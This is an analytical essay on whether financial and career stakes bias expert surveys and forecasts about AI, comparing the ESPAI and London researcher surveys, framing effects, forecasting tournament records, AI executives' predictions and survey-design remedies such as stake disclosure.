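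Asking people for one worry also leaves out their second and third. In ESPAI, about one respondent in ten put at least a 25% chance on extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. If only those people named extinction or loss of control as their main worry, about 10% of answers to an open question would mention one of these. In the London survey, the categories for existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) add up to 8.4%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. The two samples differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the surveys don't contradict each other.

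### The case against ESPAI

Critics of ESPAI object to its funding and its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that AI Impacts has taken money from Coefficient Giving and Effective Altruism Funds, which have backed work on existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He said that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required respondents to assume someone will eventually build AI that outperforms people at everything. He argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

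Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers ignore emailed survey invitations, which would leave a more junior sample.

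These critics say that worried researchers were more likely to take part, that the questions pushed answers up, and that the funders' interests shaped the survey. These are separate claims, so a reply to one may not answer the others.

### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Grace replied in a methodology FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025, mostly addressing who took part. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so most people could not have decided to take part because of the extinction questions. But it linked to earlier rounds and listed the team's affiliations, which some researchers would have recognized.

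She also shows that about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if the least worried 5% had left early and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, the median would still be 5%. However, about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, as Dietterich apparently did. If all of them would have given answers below the median, the true median would be at about the 41st percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. This assumption is extreme, because people could see only the first three pages before answering, and only the third mentioned extinction.

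In 2022, Grace sent the survey invitation under different combinations of names and logos, including Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI. The combinations of logos all got response rates of 8–9%. She warns that this was not a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the email too. Even a careful comparison of response rates could miss a bias, because a logo could attract worried researchers and put off an equal number of unworried ones without changing the rate. Comparing the answers given under each logo would be a better test.

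The strongest reply is that the median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about it. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so committed safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample.

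This evidence matters because a modest difference in response rates could have changed the headline. When ESPAI asked about the long-run impact of human-level AI, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Suppose researchers with that view were 1.37 times as likely to respond as everyone else, with response rates of about 17% and 13%. They would then make up only half of the people AI Impacts contacted:

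57.8 / 1.37 ≈ 42.2, the same as the 42.2% who gave a lower chance

Response rates can differ this much between groups, since women responded at about 66% of the overall rate. But even if worried researchers had been twice as likely to respond, they would still make up 41% of the field. So it is safer to conclude that a large share of AI researchers take catastrophe seriously than that exactly half put its probability at 5% or more.

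### Did the questions push answers up?

Grace's best reply to the first charge does little to answer the second, and may even support it. Respondents who can't remember thinking about superhuman machines probably have no settled view of their danger, so they have to come up with a number on the spot. An answer of 5% may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out." If so, the survey's wording could most easily influence the respondents who were least likely to have joined out of worry.

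ESPAI's own variations give a partial answer. AI Impacts assigned each respondent one of the first three questions below at random, and nearly everyone also answered the fourth:

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
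| Human-level AI having an "extremely bad" long-run impact, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

Dietterich is right that the fourth question assumes someone will build human-level AI. But the other three don't include that assumption, and their medians are no lower, so the assumption can't explain the 5%.

His broader complaint has more support. In the fourth question, people had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, and they gave the extremely bad outcome an average of 9%. The other questions described only the catastrophe, and their averages were 14–19%. The outcomes in the questions aren't identical, but naming only the disaster may have led some people to give it a higher probability. The third question's average was also higher than the first's, which is illogical because the first covers every way AI could cause extinction and the third covers only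 loss of control. Chance wouldn't easily explain the difference, so the words "inability to control" probably made the danger easier to imagine.

About half of respondents answered questions about everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction. Comparing their later estimates of extinction risk with the other half's would show whether thinking about everyday harms first makes people less worried about extreme ones.

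Grace also concedes that respondents gave a single probability covering both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that some of their comments suggest they were thinking mostly of something other than extinction. The 5% chance that newspapers reported of AI that "could wipe out humanity" may therefore overstate what researchers meant.

### Did the funders matter?

Grace says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that AI Impacts spent about $100,000 on paying respondents in order to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to then introduce bias for its funders. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of deliberate rigging. But funding may have been easy to find because donors who worry about extinction want surveys that ask about it. They could influence what the public hears by funding this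 survey instead of one about privacy, even if they never contacted Grace about the questions.

AI Impacts also published results that its funders might not have welcomed. In 2023, 38% of the researchers surveyed said that faster AI progress would make them optimistic about humanity's future, while 35% said slower progress would. Most considered AI alignment an important problem, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Grace also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction. This doesn't prove that the survey was neutral, but it is better evidence than Grace's assurance that it was.

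### The London team made choices too

O'Donovan and colleagues write that we should be "sceptical of those assessing technologies if they have political or financial stakes". That test applies to them too, since they work in a department that studies science and society, began the project with an interest in "democratising AI research", and concluded that AI needs more public dialogue and more research of their kind. Their field is more useful if AI's main problems are social, much as AI safety is more useful if the main problem is extinction. There is no sign that they distorted anything for this reason.

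They openly criticized ESPAI as "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings". They call the 3% a corrective to the focus on "long-term, speculative risks" and advise policymakers to work on risks of clear public concern rather than "speculating on future potential risks". Their survey can't justify that advice, because they asked researchers what worried them most but not how likely or how harmful anything was.

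They asked how AI could have a negative impact on people's lives, and took their list of possible harms from a British survey of the public. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service. A list like this draws attention to everyday life, just as a question about extinction draws attention to catastrophe.

The London team's categories affected its headline even more. Karanam acknowledges that "subjective judgment shaped the codes and categories". The team added together malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use to report that nearly 25% of answers concerned how people use AI, but it did not report a similar total for AI escaping human control. Existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together account for up to 8.4% of answers, close to misinformation at 8.8%. Adding advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified safety fears (1.6%) brings the total to as much as 12.0%, more than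 the largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6%. That total is too generous, because some of those answers were vague and some may have had more than one label. Still, the same answers could be reported as "3% worry about existential risk" or "up to 12% worry about dangerous advanced AI".

ESPAI combined extinction with disempowerment and got a larger number, while the London team separated them and got a smaller one. Both choices are defensible, but each suited the team that made it.

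The London survey is also more open to non-response bias. The team did not pay respondents. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 usable responses came from 99,516 invitations, a rate of 4.3%. The team excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys, apparently because those people had not ticked the consent box. Still, non-response alone probably didn't produce the low figure for existential risk. If people whose main worry was existential risk had been half as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 6.6%, compared with the 3.4% the survey found.

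### Asking for odds of "1 in X"

One test suggests that wording can matter far more than any of this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates in different ways how large the existential risks from AI are. One version first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates in this version were almost a million times lower. A drop that large would turn an estimate of 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

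The version with odds added examples and changed the answer format, so either could have caused the drop. The examples may have reminded people how unlikely some events are. The format may also have led people to give smaller answers, since 1 in 10 million is easy to write as odds but takes a string of zeros as a percentage. The test also doesn't show which version is closer to what people really believed. Lightning kills people every year at a known rate, so it may be a misleading comparison for a danger that has never happened.

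Grace doubts that the result undermines ESPAI. She knows of only one study that has found it, and AI researchers should be more comfortable with probabilities than most graduates. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. And if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI risk should give the lowest numbers, because they have had the most chances to see such examples. In ESPAI, their estimates were similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher.

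The last argument is good evidence about people who have thought a lot about the danger, but much weaker evidence about the respondents who had hardly thought about it. Those respondents' 5% median was Grace's best evidence that worried researchers had not inflated the result. AI Impacts could settle this by showing the same examples to a random part of its next sample before asking for odds.

### Are framing effects larger than the gaps between groups?

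The gaps that people usually blame on stakes are fairly small by comparison. Grace reports that academic and industry researchers in ESPAI both had medians of at least 5%. In the London survey, about 3% of each group named existential risk. Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to name hype (7% compared with 4%) and jobs (9% compared with 7%), neither of which looks like an attempt to protect their employers. They were less likely to name the environment, which almost none of them did, compared with 2% of university researchers. Larger differences appear when the question or the type of respondent changes:

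| Comparison | Answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI: years until a 50% chance of human-level AI, asked in two ways | 17 and 34 years | 2 |
| ESPAI: extinction from AI generally, or from inability to control it | 5% and 10% | 2 |
| ESPAI researchers and AI safety leaders in 2026 | 5% and 25% | 5 |
| ESPAI researchers and a Harvard audience | 5% and about 50% | 10 |
| College graduates: standard question, or "1 in X" after examples | | Nearly 1,000,000 |

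The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which asked attendees almost the same question as ESPAI. Their median estimate was already in the 40–60% range before the event. Slightly different wording, the use of answer ranges, and considerable advances in AI since 2023 may explain some of the gap with ESPAI, but the paper also points to the self-selected audience. The attendees gave a higher median than the safety leaders, many of whom presumably depend on grants. Choosing to attend an event about AI may predict a person's views better than having a job that depends on those views.

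Whether the "1 in X" effect is the largest depends on whether effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. A fall from 5% to 1 in 20 million is only 5 percentage points, while the safety leaders and ESPAI's researchers are 20 points apart. The ratio usually matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention. In this case, expected deaths fall from 400 million to 400.

Wording can explain a gap between two groups who answered the same question in the same survey only if it affects one group more than the other. That could easily happen with the "1 in X" wording. Safety leaders who have settled on 25% after years of thought might not change their answer after reading about lightning, while other researchers might go from 5% to 1 in 20 million. The ratio between the two groups' answers would grow from 5 to 5 million, even though nobody's stake had changed.

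## Have people with stakes forecast AI less accurately?

Comparing forecasts with what happened is the most direct test of bias, because a disagreement between two groups about AI doesn't show which one is wrong. A single bad forecast still proves little. Careful forecasters are often unlucky, and a whole group can be wrong because everyone in it had the same poor information. The evidence of bias would be stronger if a group repeatedly erred in the direction that suits its interests and people without that stake did not.

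The test works for questions that settle within a few years, but not yet for catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5% and another puts it at 25%, and both spread the risk evenly over the 74 years from 2026. The first gives a 99.7% chance that the next four years will pass without a catastrophe, and the second gives 98.5%. Four years without one would favor the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.01. Even reaching 2100 without one would favor the first by only 0.95 / 0.75 ≈ 1.27, and nobody could score the forecasts if AI killed everyone.

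### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this problem in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) by asking the same people about the near and the distant future. It recruited 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants worked through four stages of discussion over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved others' forecasts.

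The discussion barely narrowed the two groups' disagreement about extinction. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Presumably, many of the experts had built careers working on the dangers they were judging and most of the superforecasters had not, so a critic could blame the eightfold gap on the experts' stake.

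By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what then happened in AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
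| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. On each question, the experts gave the true outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The four ratios multiply to about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI better if the outcomes were independent. But one unexpected improvement in language models could have raised all four results, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

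The experts underestimated AI's progress, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had exaggerated it to make their subject seem important.

Experts expected too much of climate technology, and their forecasts were further off than those of superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in whatever technology they study, because they hope for it or because they hear about every advance. That habit would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen, so whether it looked like knowledge or wishful thinking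 would depend on which questions were examined.

Over all 38 questions, experts judging their own subjects were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two crude rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

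Superforecasters had made the same mistake about AI before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a test that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and the superforecasters missed by the widest margins. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low, so the group with more of a stake in AI's success learned faster. Outsiders could also do well, as the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was among the best calibrated.

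### A prize problem solved about a decade early

LEAP's panel has underestimated AI as well. In August and September 2025, it forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about 2040. A quarter gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

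About a year later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, showing that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs.

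The panel was wrong about the timing, though giving 60% to something that then happened was not a mistake. Its medians imply that the chance would reach 50% only in the late 2030s, or in the mid-2030s if we subtract a few years for the Clay Institute's paperwork.

The forecasts are hard to score because, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains, the question resolves as "yes" only once the Clay Institute accepts a solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. The 2027 forecast will therefore officially resolve as "no". Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, noticed this rule and gave 2% for 2027. The median expert gave 10%, which suggests that many panelists were forecasting whether a solution would be found by then, not whether the Institute would accept it. If so, they gave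 a 10% chance to something that happened more than a year before the deadline.

A panel of five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's contribution probably could not have been made without AI. A contribution to proving the Riemann hypothesis could fail this condition. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. If it is correct, the specialists could say that people would have proved the hypothesis anyway.

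The panelists' reasons are more informative about stakes than their forecasts are. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Journalists later identified it as Navier–Stokes. Experts with high forecasts often treated Hassabis's claim as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed what companies say about themselves. One expert with a low forecast cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that mathematicians were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the problems.

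Hassabis had an obvious interest in making his company look good, yet he was off by about two months and wrong about which company would do it. AI solved one of the problems 15 months after the institute's president spoke, though the president had no obvious interest in making AI look weak. Panelists who dismissed Hassabis because of his stake made their own forecasts worse. After asking himself whether Hassabis was "a serious person", Mayland gave the claim a lot of weight and put the chance by 2030 at 40%, about twice the panel's median.

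Stakes don't explain why the panel as a whole was too cautious, because industry staff, academics, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers. Even the people who solved Navier–Stokes were surprised. After OpenAI set its model to work on all six remaining problems, the researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Williams reports that after this result, but before Alpöge announced his proof, superforecasters still put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 at only 10%.

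LEAP's funding doesn't explain the error either. Murphy and colleagues disclose support from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. A funder worried about powerful AI might prefer a panel that expects it soon, but LEAP's panel has mostly expected it too late.

### How long a task can AI complete?

A second set of LEAP forecasts concerns a METR benchmark that measures the longest software tasks AI models can complete at least 80% of the time, based on how many hours each task would take a human expert. In the panel's eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long those tasks would be by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

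On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast and covered more than four-fifths of the increase experts had expected by December. AI companies have since built much stronger models, so the experts' and superforecasters' figures will very probably turn out too low as well. Some panelists may have answered after METR published its result, which would make the forecasts look better than they were.

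The panel also forecast when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. Experts said 2030, the public said 2037, and superforecasters, who have no career in AI to protect, said 2028. The experts' two medians imply that task length would more than double between April and December 2026, and then take about four years to do so again. Either experts expected progress to slow abruptly, or they answered each question without checking it against the other.

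An earlier miss is less informative, though it looks worse. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a benchmark of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the benchmark had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Each of the previous best models had solved one, and between them they had solved three. A single lucky solution raises the score by almost 7 points.

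### What the heads of AI companies predicted

Unlike LEAP's panelists, the heads of AI companies win no prizes for accurate forecasts. *Introducing LEAP* collects many of these executives' predictions. Three of the verdicts below come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions. "Open" means the deadline has not passed.

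| Who and when | Subject | Claim | Deadline | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024 | Capability | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Capability | AI will write 90% of code | 2025 | Missed |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | Capability | DeepMind and mathematicians will solve a Millennium problem | July 2026 | Missed; OpenAI solved it in September 2026 |
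| Amodei, January 2025 | Capability | AI will be better than almost all humans at almost everything | End of 2027 | Open |
| Altman, January 2025 | Capability | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably exist | January 2029 | Open |
| Musk, December 2024 | Capability | AI will be smarter than all humans combined | 2030 | Open |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | Capability | Something like AGI will exist in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Open |
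| Altman, January 2025 | Jobs | AI agents will join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Jobs | Unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2030 | Open |
| Musk, August 2025 | Jobs | AI and robots will replace all jobs | 2030 | Open |

All four predictions that have come due were too early, as we would expect from people who profit when others believe in fast progress. But four is a small sample, and the website features the most striking predictions, which are probably more extreme than what the same people say in conversation. The misses also differ in size. AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies today, so Amodei's prediction largely came true there, but later than he said. Musk's claim about AI smarter than any human has no agreed test, and Altman's depends on what counts as joining a workforce.

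LEAP's experts have erred in the opposite direction from the executives, sometimes by more. On the Millennium problems, Hassabis's forecast was two months too early, while the median expert's was roughly a decade too late. The executives' stakes may have made them too optimistic, but that would not explain why people with less to gain were too pessimistic. The simplest explanation is that almost everyone without access to unreleased models underestimated how fast the models were improving, and that executives, who had access, overstated what they saw.

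Predictions about jobs need separate treatment, because a model may be able to do a job years before employers let it. Mayland thinks AI's capabilities grow quickly but spread slowly through the economy, so he forecast that driverless cars would provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert said 7.3%. Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, which the website also scores as missed, was wrong because of this lag between capability and adoption.

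The panel and the executives disagree widely on employment. The median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, which is well below the 6.8% that past trends would suggest but far from the end of all jobs. Executives have an extra reason to exaggerate job losses, since customers who believe that AI can replace staff will pay more for it, but they also have a reason to keep quiet, since voters who expect to lose their jobs may demand regulation. Employment data for 2030 will show who was closer, and the executives' good instincts about mathematics don't help much in predicting the result.

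Predictions about economic growth are even harder to score. One without a deadline can attract investors for years without being proved wrong. Hassabis said that AI's impact would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster, but he gave no date. Amodei wrote of 20% annual growth in the developing world, but he called it a "dream scenario" and perhaps a goal, so he can't be wrong about it. Altman expects ten-person companies worth a billion dollars "pretty soon".

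### Do people expect AI just in time to save them?

Researchers can also look for wishful forecasting without waiting for outcomes. According to the Maes–Garreau law, people predict that a wonderful invention will arrive at about the latest date they could still be alive to enjoy it. Someone who hopes that advanced AI will cure aging has a stake in its arrival that may matter more to them than any salary.

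Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive around the time they die, using a database of predictions going back to 1950. For 55 predictions of human-level AI, they could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) put AI within five years of that date, before or after. Chance could easily produce this result, because if the gaps between AI's predicted arrival and the predictor's death were spread evenly over 45 years, 22% would fall in a ten-year window.

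AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* adds a simpler check on a later version of the data. If people tied their forecasts to their own deaths, older people would expect AI much sooner than younger people would. The correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, which is close to zero. AI Impacts counts this as evidence against strong wishful thinking, but notes that human-level AI might not save anyone from dying. Uploading our minds into computers would, and Pattie Maes, one of the law's namesakes, reportedly found a close match between forecasts and lifespans among people who predicted it, though nobody kept the data.

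Armstrong and Sotala did find a pattern that suits people's careers. Of the 95 predictions with dates, 34 (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. One unflattering explanation is that 20 years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but far enough that nobody can prove them wrong before they retire. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, which would suggest that expertise didn't help. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, not whether they were experts.

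Armstrong found differences when he re-sorted the predictions by occupation. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. So the people whose careers depended most on AGI expected it soonest. Their careers may have made them hopeful, but selection could produce the same figures, because few people would devote a career to something they expected in 100 years. The data were also very sparse.

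### Does accuracy about progress carry over to danger?

In the XPT, the correlations between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. A modest link could still exist. Accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, ranging from hydrogen prices to bioweapons, and luck affects anyone's score on so few. If luck accounted for half the variation in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero in a sample of 169 people.

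Someone who is right about how fast AI will improve may still be wrong about its safety. An engineer at an AI company sees every month how fast the models are improving, and soon finds out when a forecast was wrong. But the engineer gets no such feedback on whether safeguards would hold against a system far more capable than today's. Employees who hoped for fast progress have so far seen it, and a good record of predicting progress could make them overconfident about safety.

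Superforecasters have little to gain from any answer about AI, but they have repeatedly underestimated its progress, and this could have lowered their estimates of the danger. Someone who thinks very powerful AI is unlikely this century will also think it is unlikely to kill everyone. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38% may therefore be based partly on expectations about progress that have already proved wrong. The same may be true, to a lesser extent, of the experts' estimate of 3%.

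Superforecasters do change their minds about AI. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's importance by 2040, they raised their average answer by 0.39 levels, about twice as much as experts and more than five times as much as the public. But the question didn't cover danger, and a forecaster can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to be more dangerous.

More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the danger of advanced AI widely known, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again look better informed about how fast AI is moving, but that still won't show which group better estimated the risk of extinction, where their forecasts differed eightfold.

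## How can a survey or expert elicitation limit the effect of stakes?

Nobody can yet check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against outcomes, so a survey team has to limit the effect of stakes while it plans the survey and collects the answers. Good design can do a lot to reduce lopsided sampling and dishonest answers, but much less to reduce bias that respondents don't know they have.

### Deciding whom to ask

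A team that recruits people before defining its population can't tell who is missing. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Many of the experts came through research groups, academic networks and professional contacts, and only two worked in industry. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think the subject is important. Nobody can say by how much, because there is no list of the whole field to compare the sample with.

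LEAP's team first listed 1,773 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, using sources such as citation rankings, conference papers and the staff of leading institutions. When it needed more respondents, it invited people from a longer list but kept the original list as its definition of the population, so it could measure who was missing. Murphy and colleagues report that 14% of the people invited had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of those who responded. Staff of leading AI labs were under-represented. The sample therefore had too few people with equity and too many with links to the safety movement.

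Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving some people's answers more weight than others'. In the simplest version of this method, the weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the respondents:

- staff of leading AI labs: 18% / 8% = 2.25
- people with ties to effective altruism: 14% / 28% = 0.5

The method adjusts for several characteristics in turn, including age and gender, until the sample roughly matches the population on all of them. This adjustment hardly changed the panel's overall forecasts.

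Weighting assumes that the lab employees who responded think like those who didn't. If only the most worried employees respond, counting each of them 2.25 times makes the error worse. A team can test the assumption by picking 100 non-respondents at random and offering them a much larger payment to answer three questions. Some will still refuse, but if those who answer are less worried than the original respondents, the team at least learns the direction of the error.

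LEAP's measure of ties to effective altruism also combines a stake with a belief. It covers people whose employer has taken money from the movement's funders, people who publicly endorse the movement, and anyone who works on AI safety. Murphy and colleagues deliberately made it broad to get an upper bound. A survey about stakes would need separate questions about who pays for a person's work and what that person believes.

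Such a survey also needs a quota for each type of stake. Otherwise, it may end up with hundreds of professors and hardly anyone with equity. It needs about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference on a yes-or-no question, and about 400 to detect a 10-point difference. LEAP had 20 people from the five leading companies. The team should choose people at random within each group, because filling a quota with the first volunteers would select the people who most want to be heard.

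### Asking respondents about their stakes

Few people will tell a researcher exactly how many shares they own, and an exact figure could identify them. Broad bands avoid both problems.

| Stake | What to ask | Possible bands |
|---|---|---|
| Equity in AI companies | Current value, and when the respondent can sell | None; under $100,000; $100,000 to $1 million; $1 million to $10 million; more |
| Grants | Share of pay that comes from AI safety funders and, separately, from AI companies | None; under a quarter; a quarter to a half; more |
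| Consulting | Income in the past year from companies or groups with an interest in AI policy | None; under $10,000; $10,000 to $100,000; more |
| Job exposure | Share of income already lost to AI | None; under 10%; 10% to 50%; more |

Some scientific bodies already have detailed rules about which interests experts should declare. The World Health Organization (WHO) asks about the interests of an expert's partner and employer as well as the expert's own, and treats an expectation of future funding as a possible conflict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, lets people leave out broadly diversified mutual funds and pensions that they don't control. Without that exemption, almost anyone with a pension would have something to declare.

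Under the IPCC's policy (2024), a pending job application counts as a current interest, but the possibility of applying does not. That is sensible for an official body, which can't investigate people's hopes, but a survey can ask respondents how likely they are to seek a job at an AI company in the next two years.

The team should then publish the results for each band, merging any band with fewer than about ten people so that nobody can work out who said what. It should also ask half of the respondents about their stakes before the questions on risk and the other half afterwards. If the two groups answer the risk questions differently, being reminded of their stakes affects what people say about AI.

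### How disclosure can backfire

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure, which is meant to let readers discount a biased opinion, can leave them worse off. In their experiment, which Cain's dissertation of the same name describes in full, 147 students estimated the value of coins in six jars. Some were advisers, who examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others were estimators, who read an adviser's suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

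Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more if the estimator guessed too high. Advisers also wrote down their own best estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could measure how much they exaggerated. The averages were:

| What the adviser earned money for | Advice | Advice minus adviser's own estimate | Estimator's guess | Estimator's error |
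|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $0.82 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about their incentive. Estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advisers' figures rose by $4.

The experiment was flawed because most people underestimated the jars' value, so inflated advice often brought them closer to the truth, and undisclosed bias did not hurt the estimators on average. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the prices of real houses in Pittsburgh, which participants could judge better. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict of interest.

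Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest seem to exaggerate more for two reasons. Some expect listeners to discount their advice, so they compensate in advance, though Loewenstein and colleagues mention a smaller group who toned their advice down to avoid looking dishonest. Others feel that a warning makes exaggeration fair. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a study in which people judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

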